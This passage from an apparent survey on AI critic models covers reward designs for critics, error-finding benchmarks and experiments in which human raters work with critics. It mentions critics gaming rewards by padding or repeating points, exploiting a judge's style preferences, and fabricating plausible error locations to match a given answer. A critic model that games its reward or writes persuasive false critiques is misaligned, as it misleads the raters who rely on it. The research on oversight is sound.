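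The critic DeepCritic must name the first wrong step in a solution or declare the solution correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that judgment is right and 0 otherwise, so leaking doesn't help it. The right judgment is also harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict, since a ten-step solution allows eleven different judgments.

The labels come either from people, through PRM800K, or from an automatic procedure. For the automatic labels, Yang and colleagues cut a failed solution off after each step and have a model finish it several times from that point. They call a step the first error if every attempt from that step and from all later ones fails, while more than half of the attempts from each earlier step succeed. They discard failed solutions in which no step meets this test. They also check the intermediate steps of solutions with a correct final answer, since a faulty step can still lead to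 a correct answer.

Training on 14,200 automatically labeled examples raised the critic's average score on six test sets from 54.1 to 63.5, and training on 40,700 human-labeled ones raised it to 67.1. Because the human-labeled set was also larger, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the quality of the labels and how much from their number. Like the check in SPC, the automatic labels mark the point where a particular model stops recovering, which may come later than the actual mistake.

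### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic trained on critiques with correct verdicts can judge solutions accurately but do little to improve them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic by imitation on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only those with the right verdict on the solution. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its verdicts were 80.6% accurate, compared with 51.8% when the policy judged its own solutions. But revising with a critique raised the share of problems the policy solved only from 14.4% to 15.0%. When the researchers read the critiques, they often found correct verdicts based on flawed or superficial reasoning, and vague suggestions for fixing the error.

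The 80.6% is also less impressive than it sounds. Only 14.4% of the policy's solutions were right, so unless the researchers balanced the sample, a critic that called every solution wrong would have been right about 86% of the time.

Tang and colleagues therefore combined two rewards:

*R* = *R*ⱼ + *λR*ᵣ.

*R*ⱼ is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. *R*ᵣ is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only when the solution was wrong and the critic called it wrong. The weight *λ* sets how much the revisions matter. When revising, the policy receives only the critic's suggestions, not its full reasoning, which makes it somewhat harder but not impossible for the critic to leak an answer.

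They also varied the two rewards separately, and the result complicates the warning. Starting from the imitation-trained critic, they first rewarded only verdicts, which raised the policy's score after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%. Further training with only that reward brought the score to 19.6%, while the same amount of further training with the revision reward added brought it to 21.2%. About three quarters of the total gain would therefore have come from rewarding verdicts alone. For a critic built on a stronger reasoning model, the revision stage slightly lowered the score on two of the three test sets.

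Rewarding verdicts thus seems to work better in reinforcement learning than one would expect from the imitation experiment. The training set contained at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, so a critic could not do well by always giving the same verdict. During training, the critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens. The critic apparently had to examine the solutions more closely to judge them reliably. It also got better at locating the wrong step, although it had no step labels to learn from.

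Many tasks, such as open-ended writing, have no tests and no single right answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) extends the method to these tasks by using preferences instead, rewarding a critic when the response revised with its critique is preferred. A critic can therefore gain reward from any bias in the preferences, for instance by recommending a style that the judge likes.

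### Rewards for matching human critiques

None of these rewards depends directly on what the critique says about the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the critique with one a person wrote. Its critics are generative reward models, which read two answers to the same request, write a critique of both and name the better one. A model that guesses will be right half the time.

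A correct choice came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a specialized 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers called a critique flawed if it did not match the main points of the human one, so a sound critique that raised different points would also count as flawed.

To choose a way of scoring critiques, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 of them by hand. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was correct, it agreed with their labels only 49% of the time. When it instead extracted the core arguments from the human and model critiques and compared them, agreement rose to 86%. They used this second method in training. A critic that chooses the wrong answer gets 0, and one whose output has an invalid format gets −1. A critic that chooses the right answer gets

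*R* = 1 + *λP*,

where *P* is 1 if the F1 between the two sets of core arguments exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used F1 because rewarding recall alone had taught the critic to write too many points, which increased the chance of covering the points humans had made. Its performance on benchmarks also fell. Even with F1, the critic began to repeat identical points in long training runs, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

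Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples came with a human critique. For the others, a second model learned to predict the reward. This model had to keep learning during training because its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. Giving the extra reward only where human critiques existed, and rewarding only the choice elsewhere, worked worse than not using the critiques at all.

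Wang and colleagues report that the critique reward raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter critic's choices on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. But the seven scores they list for the critic trained with this reward average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. The critiques also became more useful. When another model edited programs using them, 87.2% of the results were correct on a standard programming test, compared with 82.3% for critiques from a critic that had learned only from choices.

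*EnGRICH* replaces the comparison of two texts with a checklist. One model writes the key points that a good critique of the two answers should contain, having first learned from human critiques what such points look like. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, the last meaning that the critique misstates it. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the score is

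*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A misstated point therefore carries a larger penalty than an omitted one. A critic that chooses the right answer gets 1 + *λq*, so it can earn partial credit where Wang and colleagues would give full credit or none.

The checklist also helps when every sampled critique leads to the wrong choice. All the rewards are zero in that case, so, as with CTRL, the critic learns nothing from the group. The method gives the critic one of its failed attempts and the labeled checklist, but not the right answer, and lets it try again. If the critic now chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces the failed one.

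With 12,000 human critiques among 60,000 examples, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter one. Both baselines used the same kind of reinforcement learning but rewarded only correct choices. In the same experiments, the method of Wang and colleagues gained 0.3 points on the smaller model and lost 0.2 on the larger. Whether agreement with human critiques helps therefore depends heavily on how it is scored.

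For the larger model, adding the checklist score to the reward lowered the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. But when the researchers stopped training the checklist writer after its initial stage on human critiques, the larger model's average accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the baseline without a checklist. The further training is partly circular, because on examples without a human critique, the checklist writer is rewarded when its checklists score critiques with the right choice above those with the wrong one. It could learn to write points that favor the better answer without explaining why it is better.

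Although *q* resembles F1, it counts only points on the checklist, so a critic could add ten false alarms about other matters without lowering its score. The critics' outputs stayed about as long as those of the baselines, which suggests that they did not exploit this by padding, at least in these fairly short training runs.

### One critique, scored in each way

Consider a function that should average a list of scores and skip missing entries:

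```
def average(scores):
    valid = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
    if not valid:
        return 0
    return sum(valid) / len(scores)
```

Somebody has changed `len(valid)` in the last line to `len(scores)`. For a score of 10 and one missing score, the function now returns 5 instead of 10. A critic writes: "The last line is wrong. It crashes when all scores are missing. Divide by `len(valid)` instead." The location and the fix are right, but the reason is false, because when all scores are missing the function returns 0 before it reaches the last line.

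SPC's rule gives the critic full reward for calling the code wrong. CTRL's rule also gives it full reward, because the policy makes the suggested change and the function then passes its tests.

For the matching methods, suppose the critic also compared the function with a correct version and rightly preferred the correct one. A human critique makes two points: the last line divides by the wrong count, and the average is therefore too low when some scores are missing. The model's critique also makes two claims, and one of them matches. F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, which does not exceed Wang and colleagues' threshold. On a checklist with the same two points, the model's critique matches one and misstates the other, so *q* = 2 / (2 + 0 + 2) = 0.5. With *λ* set to 1, the rewards are as follows.

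| Method | Basis of the reward | Reward | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPC, by Chen and colleagues | Correct verdict on the code | 1 | 1 |
| CTRL, by Xie and colleagues | Revised function passes the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Critique similarity, by Wang and colleagues | Correct choice, and F1 above 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Checklist, in *EnGRICH* | Correct choice, plus the checklist score | 1.5 | 2 |

Only the matching methods reduce the critic's reward for the false reason, and they can do so only because the reference is correct. If the human critique had also said that the function crashes, and the checklist had repeated the mistake, both methods would have given the critic the maximum reward.

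## Tests on outputs whose errors are already known

A simple way to test a critic is to use solutions whose errors experts have already marked. The critic sees the problem and the solution but not the marks, and researchers compare its findings with the experts'. The test set also includes correct solutions, so that a critic can't do well by rejecting everything. Marking the errors is slow, but researchers can then reuse the marks to test every new model.

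### Detecting, placing and explaining an error

A critic can know that a solution is wrong without knowing where or why. One problem in *ProcessBench* is to find the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A language model reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. Therefore cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
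4. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This gives *n* = 28, but the right answer is 152. The first error is in step 3. Cosine really is symmetric about 180°, but cos(180° − *θ*) equals −cos *θ*, so the model lost a minus sign. Here are four comments that critics might make:

| Comment | Detects the error | Places it | Explains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The answer should be 152." | yes | no | no |
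| "Step 4 is wrong, because cos(−28°) is −cos 28°." | yes | no | no |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because cosine is not symmetric about 180°." | yes | yes | no |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because cos(180° − *θ*) is −cos *θ*." | yes | yes | yes |

All four critics pass a test that only requires them to judge whether the solution is correct. The first could have solved the problem itself and ignored the steps, but a rater would still know from its comment to look for a mistake. The second comment would be harmful as a training label because it would penalize a valid step and not the faulty one.

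### FindTheFlaws

The five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* cover more fields than most such tests, and the researchers scored detection and explanation separately.

| Dataset | Material | Origin of the flaws | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions in biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4's drafts, which experts usually revised | 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs |
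| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in math, science and engineering | Errors that GPT-4 inserted into expert solutions | The researchers |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted, and its arguments about the programs | Two programmers per problem |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, half of them for the wrong answer | At least two specialists per sentence |

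The annotation differed by subject. For the medical questions, the researchers deliberately chose a set on which GPT-4 was wrong 80% of the time. Clinicians then explained what was wrong with its reasoning, without seeing the answer key, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For the science questions, specialists rewrote the flawed solutions to fool a non-expert with internet access, while keeping one unambiguous first error. The programming bugs had to make the code fail a test case, and GPT-4 had to have missed them.

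Specialists judged every sentence in CELS. At least one of the two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences about surgery, but both objected to only 598. The researchers left the disputed sentences out of the scoring, and *FindTheFlaws* also left out 97 medical questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer, so the scores apply to the clearer cases.

The models' two tasks were to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, to describe the error. A Claude model then judged whether the description matched the expert's, which could favor some ways of describing an error over others. The table gives the best model's result on each task, with a comparison where available.

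| Test | Correct or flawed, F1: best model | Comparison | Error described correctly: best model | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.80 | none | 69% | 79%* |
| TheoremQA | 0.87 | none | 87% | 91%* |
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |
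| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The comparison scores come from human experts, except for the two marked with an asterisk. Those come from OpenAI's o3, which researchers gave the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked to describe the first error. The F1 scores measure success at identifying correct solutions, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages for describing errors.

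On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was. A ranking based only on verdicts would not have shown this difference.

The large lead over clinicians calls for some caution because the comparison was with a single clinician, and a doctor can reasonably object to a different problem in the same answer. The questions also come from a collection made public in 2021, so newer models may have learned the answers in training. A critic that has learned the right answer can reject a wrong one without finding the flaw, although it would still have to describe the flaw to pass the second task.

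Performance was lowest on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, such as correctly calling a program faulty but blaming the wrong line. The best model identified the problem with such arguments 40% of the time. The programmers did so only 26% of the time, so part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about what the main problem is. After reviewing common failures, the researchers concluded that models find flaws more easily when the argument reaches a wrong conclusion.

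In these 2025 results, the strongest models tested were o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best models already matched or beat the experts on most of the datasets, which leaves little room to measure improvement in newer ones.

### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics has the most established tests of whether critics can locate errors. *ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions, and for each one a critic must either identify the earliest wrong step or declare the solution correct. Asking only for the earliest error avoids the debatable question of whether later steps are wrong when a solver computes *x* = 2 instead of 3 and then does valid algebra with it.

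The score is

*F* = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step, and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Papers often call this F1, but it doesn't involve precision. "Balanced F1" is a clearer name. A critic that never reports an error gets zero, since *a* is zero.

In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a critic with only 14 billion parameters, but compares it mostly with models from 2024 and early 2025. On the hardest of the four subsets, the critic named the first wrong step in 72.5% of faulty solutions, close to o1-mini's 74.8%. But it accepted only 78.3% of correct solutions, compared with 91.7% for o1-mini, so the gap on that subset came mostly from false alarms.

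Some steps in a solution look like mistakes until a later step uses them. Zhang and colleagues' critic reads the rest of the solution, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps, before it judges a step. When they withheld the later steps, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When they included the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases.

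The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from open models of 2024, and stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Math specialists spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps. Meta's Llama 3.3, which had scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, scored 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. Its published scores imply that it reported very few errors, accepting about 98% of the correct solutions and locating the first error in only about 1% of the faulty ones.

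Even the strong models were much better at detecting errors than at locating them. Pandit and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of *a* and *b*. GPT-5 reached 89.7% when it only had to tell faulty solutions from correct ones, but 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.7% to 52.5%.

Part of this drop came from the prompt. When the researchers had the models label every step and took the first one labeled wrong, GPT-5 reached 76.7% and Gemini 66.1%. The detection scores also used labels for every step, so correct solutions count the same way in both scores, and the remaining gap comes entirely from faulty solutions. By this calculation, GPT-5 rejected the solution but misidentified the first error in about 26% of faulty solutions, and Gemini did so in about 39%.

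Later models find more of the errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps in the same solutions. The researchers ran it eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it, which raises recall but adds false alarms. The labels also count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, so one mistake can produce several wrong steps, and the share of mistakes found may differ from 90%.

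### Checking the answer instead of the argument

In *ProcessBench*, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems that had a correct final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions in the hardest subset. A critic that judges solutions by their final answers would miss all of these errors.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much critics depend on a solution's final answer. The test used 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for very difficult physics questions. Any errors were the models' own. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions, 24 had a right answer but a false step, and the other 130 were sound.

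Without access to the official answer, the eight critics flagged an average of 62% of the faulty solutions but identified the step containing the error in only 26%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best at detection, flagging 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. A DeepSeek model flagged 97% of the faulty solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

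Experts also have trouble locating the exact step where an error occurs. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They disagreed most often over how to treat exploratory reasoning. Such disagreement limits how high a critic can reasonably score, but it doesn't explain all of the critics' misses. On 19 solutions where the physicists, a separate debate between language models and the final label all agreed on the step, the critics identified it only 38% of the time.

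Yeadon and colleagues then gave the critics the official answer. The share of wrong-answer solutions that the critics flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, but the sample is so small that the true effect could be zero. Most of these false steps were harmless, and only two undermined the argument for the answer.

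The next experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers changed only the answer they presented as official. When they presented a faulty solution's own wrong answer as correct, the critics flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. In 177 cases, a critic had found the exact step with the error before it was given any answer. Given the false answer, it accepted the solution in 55% of those cases.

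Conversely, when the researchers paired a sound solution with a wrong official answer, the critic's flag rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the critic blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. It had apparently inferred from the answer that the solution contained an error, then picked a place for it. Such a critique could easily persuade a rater because it looks like a careful reading.

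Trusting an official answer is sensible only when the answer is reliable, and Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer faulty in 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. A test that supplies the answer also overstates what a critic could do on new work, where nobody knows the answer yet. On the solutions in their study, a program that only compared final answers with the official ones would have reached 89% balanced accuracy, more than any critic reached without the official answer.

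### Errors missing from the answer key

These tests can't count errors that the experts missed, and they often exclude the ones experts disagreed about. *ProcessBench* kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed on the same step, which excluded about 30% of the solutions. The annotators had reference solutions to help them. A critic would probably score lower on the discarded solutions than on the ones that were kept.

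Barkallah and colleagues came closer to testing on errors that nobody has noticed by collecting 100 mathematics research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had corrected after posting them. Their method has a language model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each module separately. In one olympiad solution, a lemma proved that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*, but a later step used the lemma as if it showed that all the nonzero elements had the same sign. Restating what the lemma had proved made the mismatch visible.

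On the research papers, this method found clearly more of the known errors than having the same model read the original proof, and it raised fewer objections that matched no known error. The answer key contains only errors that the papers' authors disclosed, so some unmatched objections may be correct. The researchers therefore treat the number of unmatched objections as an upper limit on false alarms.

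Most of these papers had a single known error, so they provide little evidence about how critics handle work with many errors. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested that case with DeltaBench, whose 1,236 chains of reasoning average about 4,400 tokens. Critics had to find every faulty section. The best model at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, had a recall of 57% and a precision of 37%, and critics generally did worse on longer chains. They were better at spotting calculation errors than poor choices of strategy. These scores are old, but tests that stop at the first error can't update them because they set a different task.

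Recent tests on longer work use the records of AI agents, which may take many actions before a task fails. Zhang and colleagues report that their critic named the earliest wrong step in 54% of such records, but named both the step and the responsible part of the agent correctly in only 39%. In *CatchBench* (2026), critics had to name the decisive mistake in runs already known to have failed, so the test measures only how well they locate mistakes. GPT-5.5 named the right one 45% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it in about half of the runs. The critics saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of the evidence may have been cut off.

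## Experiments in which raters work with a critic

A critic that finds errors doesn't necessarily help a rater, who may reject a correct comment or accept a false one. To measure its effect directly, researchers have people review the same kind of output with and without a critic. It is hard to tell whether raters with a critic judged more accurately or only reported more problems.

### Hidden errors in summaries

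Saunders and colleagues gave each rater a text, a question about one topic in it and a summary that answered the question. The rater had to write as many different critiques as possible and rate the summary from 1 to 7. The researchers chose texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens because they expected a critic's help to make more difference on long texts.

Raters with help also saw eight critiques written by the model, with duplicates removed. Each critique appeared beside the model's own estimate of its helpfulness, and these estimates determined the order. A rater could copy a critique with one click and then edit it.

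Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and the same person wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading. Six raters worked on each question, so that each summary had one rater with help and one without. None of the raters had seen the text before, and they had no time limit.

With the model's help, raters submitted about 50% more critiques in little extra time. Most of these came from the model, and raters edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. The share of the model's own summaries in which raters found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Reports of minor flaws and omissions increased most, but reports of serious flaws and inaccuracies also increased.

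These counts alone don't prove that the raters judged better. Suppose a summary is perfect, the critic claims it leaves out an important event, and a hurried rater agrees. The number of critiques goes up and the rating goes down, as they would if the critique were correct.

The misleading summaries were meant to solve this problem. Their writers tried to include severe errors that a reader would take a long time to notice, and wrote down the critique they had in mind, usually one per summary. In one case, the question was what happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990. The misleading summary says soldiers came to take Yafa's mother, but in the text they took the father. The critic pointed this out, and a rater without help noticed it too.

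The inserted error was recorded before any rater or critic saw the summary, so accepting a false critique doesn't count as finding it. Raters found the error 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and probably not due to chance.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. With help, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but by these figures invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Valid critiques that raised a new problem went from 0.18 to 0.24, a difference well within the margin of error.

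The check covers only the misleading summaries. For the model's own summaries, where errors occur naturally, the evidence still consists of counts and ratings. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that positive results might not carry over to harder tasks. On the other hand, a critic has less room to help on an easy task.

### People and CriticGPT reviewing code together

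In experiments by McAleese and colleagues, some contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

These human-critic teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, on both inserted and human-detected bugs, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than those of CriticGPT alone. On human-detected bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, with a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of the same contractors slightly more often, 62.8% of the time. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so adding a person did not clearly make the critiques better overall.

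People mainly helped by removing bad comments. To see how much this is worth, it helps to know how the researchers control the length of CriticGPT's critiques. Their search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

*r* + *wn*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique quotes, and *w* is a weight the researchers choose. A higher *w* produces longer critiques, which cover more real problems but also contain more false alarms and nitpicks. The teams achieved a better combination than CriticGPT reached at any of the settings the researchers tried. A person deleting comments therefore did something that simply asking the critic for fewer comments could not.

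In RLHF, raters usually choose between answers rather than write critiques. McAleese and colleagues tested this choice directly on the difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques, which came from an early critic, did not significantly help. This was the only CriticGPT experiment that compared people's choices with a known right answer, but it used a weaker critic than the other experiments did.

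### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

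The 6% and 24% come from different sets of answers. Contractors saw an answer with a critique only if CriticGPT had reported a problem in it, whereas the 6% appears to come from flawless answers in general. If CriticGPT has any skill at picking out faulty answers, contractors would have downgraded more of the answers it flagged even without reading its critiques. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects both which answers CriticGPT flagged and how its critiques affected the contractors.

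For a developer who wants to clean up training data, the selection may be useful enough. Suppose the critic reports a problem in 300 of 1,000 answers rated flawless. Contractors would review those 300 and downgrade 72. Without a critic, they would review all 1,000 and downgrade 60. If the critic reported problems in only 200 answers, they would downgrade 48, which is fewer in total but still four times as many per review as without a critic. The paper doesn't give the share of answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so we can't say which case is closer to the truth.

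Reviewing the same selected answers without the critiques would separate the two effects. It would not show whether the downgrades were correct, because these answers had no recorded errors and a persuasive but false critique could also have lowered a rating. The researchers improved the selection further by prioritizing answers whose critiques scored highly with the reward model, which made contractors more likely to find a problem and reduced false alarms.

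### Error marks for translations

Translation researchers already have people mark exactly where each error is, so they can compare a critic's marks directly with a person's. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained raters mark each faulty span and record its type and severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, typically with five penalty points for a major error and one for a minor error. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark each span and its severity but not its type, then score the translation from 0 to 100 themselves.

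Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 fill in the ESA marks before a person saw the translation. Raters could delete, move or add marks and change their severity, and they still gave the final score unaided. The study used 207 English segments, averaging 18 words, with German translations by twelve systems and one person. These came from the 2023 evaluation of the Conference on Machine Translation, an annual competition between translation systems.

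| Measure | Without help | With GPT-4's marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per span | 71 | 31 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Rater marked an inserted error | 56% | 71% |
| Rater scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% |

More marked spans do not necessarily mean more true errors. GPT-4 alone marked 1.51 spans per segment, using a method the researchers chose because it tends to mark too much rather than too little. If raters had left every mark in place, the number of spans would also have more than tripled. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes the increase as a gain in error recall, but measuring recall requires knowing how many true errors the translations contain, which nobody had established.

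The drop in seconds per span is misleading for the same reason, since marks the machine supplies take a person almost no time. The time per segment, which is what an employer pays for, fell by only about 10%. It is also unclear how the researchers averaged the time per span, because 58 seconds divided by 0.45 spans is 129 seconds, not 71.

Another difficulty is that the two groups of raters differed. The figures without help came from eight bilingual raters in an earlier experiment, and those with help came from 21 professional translators. The earlier experiment, described in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), also had ten translators mark the same material without help, and they marked 1.00 spans per segment. The raters with help marked 63% more than these ten translators, a much smaller increase than the one in the table.

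The last two rows of the table come from attention checks. The researchers replaced part of a translation with nonsense, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and made sure that GPT-4's marks did not cover it, so a rater who looked only at the marked passages would miss it. Raters with help marked the nonsense more often than those without, which suggests that they kept reading the unmarked text. But they were less likely to score the damaged version lower than the original. Perhaps the existing marks had already lowered the original's score, which averaged 75.8 with help and 79.5 without.

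These checks also lowered the raters' trust. They accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before a check and 73% in the one just after. But they made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually stop checking GPT-4's work.

GPT-4 marked nothing in 24% of segments, and raters added nothing to almost nine in ten of those. Zouhar and colleagues see this as confirmation that GPT-4 missed few errors, but it is weak confirmation, because a rater who trusted GPT-4 would also add nothing. Unassisted raters also averaged only 0.45 spans per segment, so they must have left at least 55% of segments unmarked. Still, skipping the segments GPT-4 left unmarked would save about a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of translation systems.

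The correlation between two raters' scores was also higher with help, at 0.53 instead of 0.38. Part of this increase is automatic, since both raters started from the same marks, which ra agreement whether or not the marks were right. Comparing the scores with those of the conference's own MQM raters, who worked separately, is a better test. That correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, and the switch to professional translators may account for some of the increase.

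GPT-4 also produced one of the competing sets of translations. That set ranked first both by GPT-4's own marks and among the raters who started from those marks. Zouhar and colleagues recognize this as a likely bias and suggest marking errors with two different models. The same problem could arise in RLHF whenever the critic and the policy come from the same model, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT did.

### Correcting earlier marks

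*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of marks a rater could start from: the rater's own earlier marks, another rater's, and a language model's. The raters worked on news texts from the same 2023 evaluation, translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. All of them were professional translators who regularly used MQM.

Three raters first marked each document from scratch. One later reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks by language models, one by the GPT-4 method that Zouhar and colleagues used and one by a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro trained for the task. Nobody told the raters where the marks came from.

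The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the earlier marks. Each cell gives the figure for Chinese to English first, then the figure for English to German.

| Source of the earlier marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rater's own | 10.9 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 81.3 / 83.4 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another rater | 25.3 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
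| A language model | 28.7 / 24.9 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 48.0 / 47.5 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

Raters deleted only slightly more of the models' marks than of their colleagues', although they changed about twice as many. The main difference was that they added many more marks to the models' than to their colleagues'. In the first pass, people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the models, so a rater who started from a model's marks still had most of the errors left to mark.

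Even professionals who reviewed their own work added 30% to 41% more marks, so some of the apparent benefit of a critic may come from looking twice. A rater who starts from a model's marks goes through the translation only once, which avoids this confusion. Starting from a model's marks took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

Riley and colleagues tested whether the marks improved by measuring how well different raters' marks agreed. Their measure, a character-level F1, is high when two raters mark the same characters and gives half credit if they disagree on severity. For marks made from scratch, it was 0.31 for Chinese to English and 0.32 for English to German. When both raters had reviewed earlier human marks, it rose to as much as 0.37 and 0.39. The researchers compared only sets of marks with no rater in common, so the gain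 can't come from two raters copying the same earlier marks.

They then used these reviewed human marks as a reference to test the help from language models. Starting from a model's marks instead of from scratch raised the raters' agreement with the reference by 0 to 0.06, depending on the language pair and on which raters they compared. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence than the agreement between raters in the ESA experiment, because the reference marks did not start from a model's output. Still, agreement with other people doesn't guarantee that a rater is right. The reference would lack any error that people generally overlook, so a rater who marked such an error with a model's help would lose agreement.

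### False marks

Zouhar and colleagues used attention checks to test whether raters notice an error that the machine missed, whereas Riley and colleagues tested whether raters reject an error that doesn't exist. For one document per language pair, Riley and colleagues added false marks to those of the rater who had found the most errors. Each false mark covered one or two random tokens that none of the three raters had marked, and was labeled as a major error of a random type.

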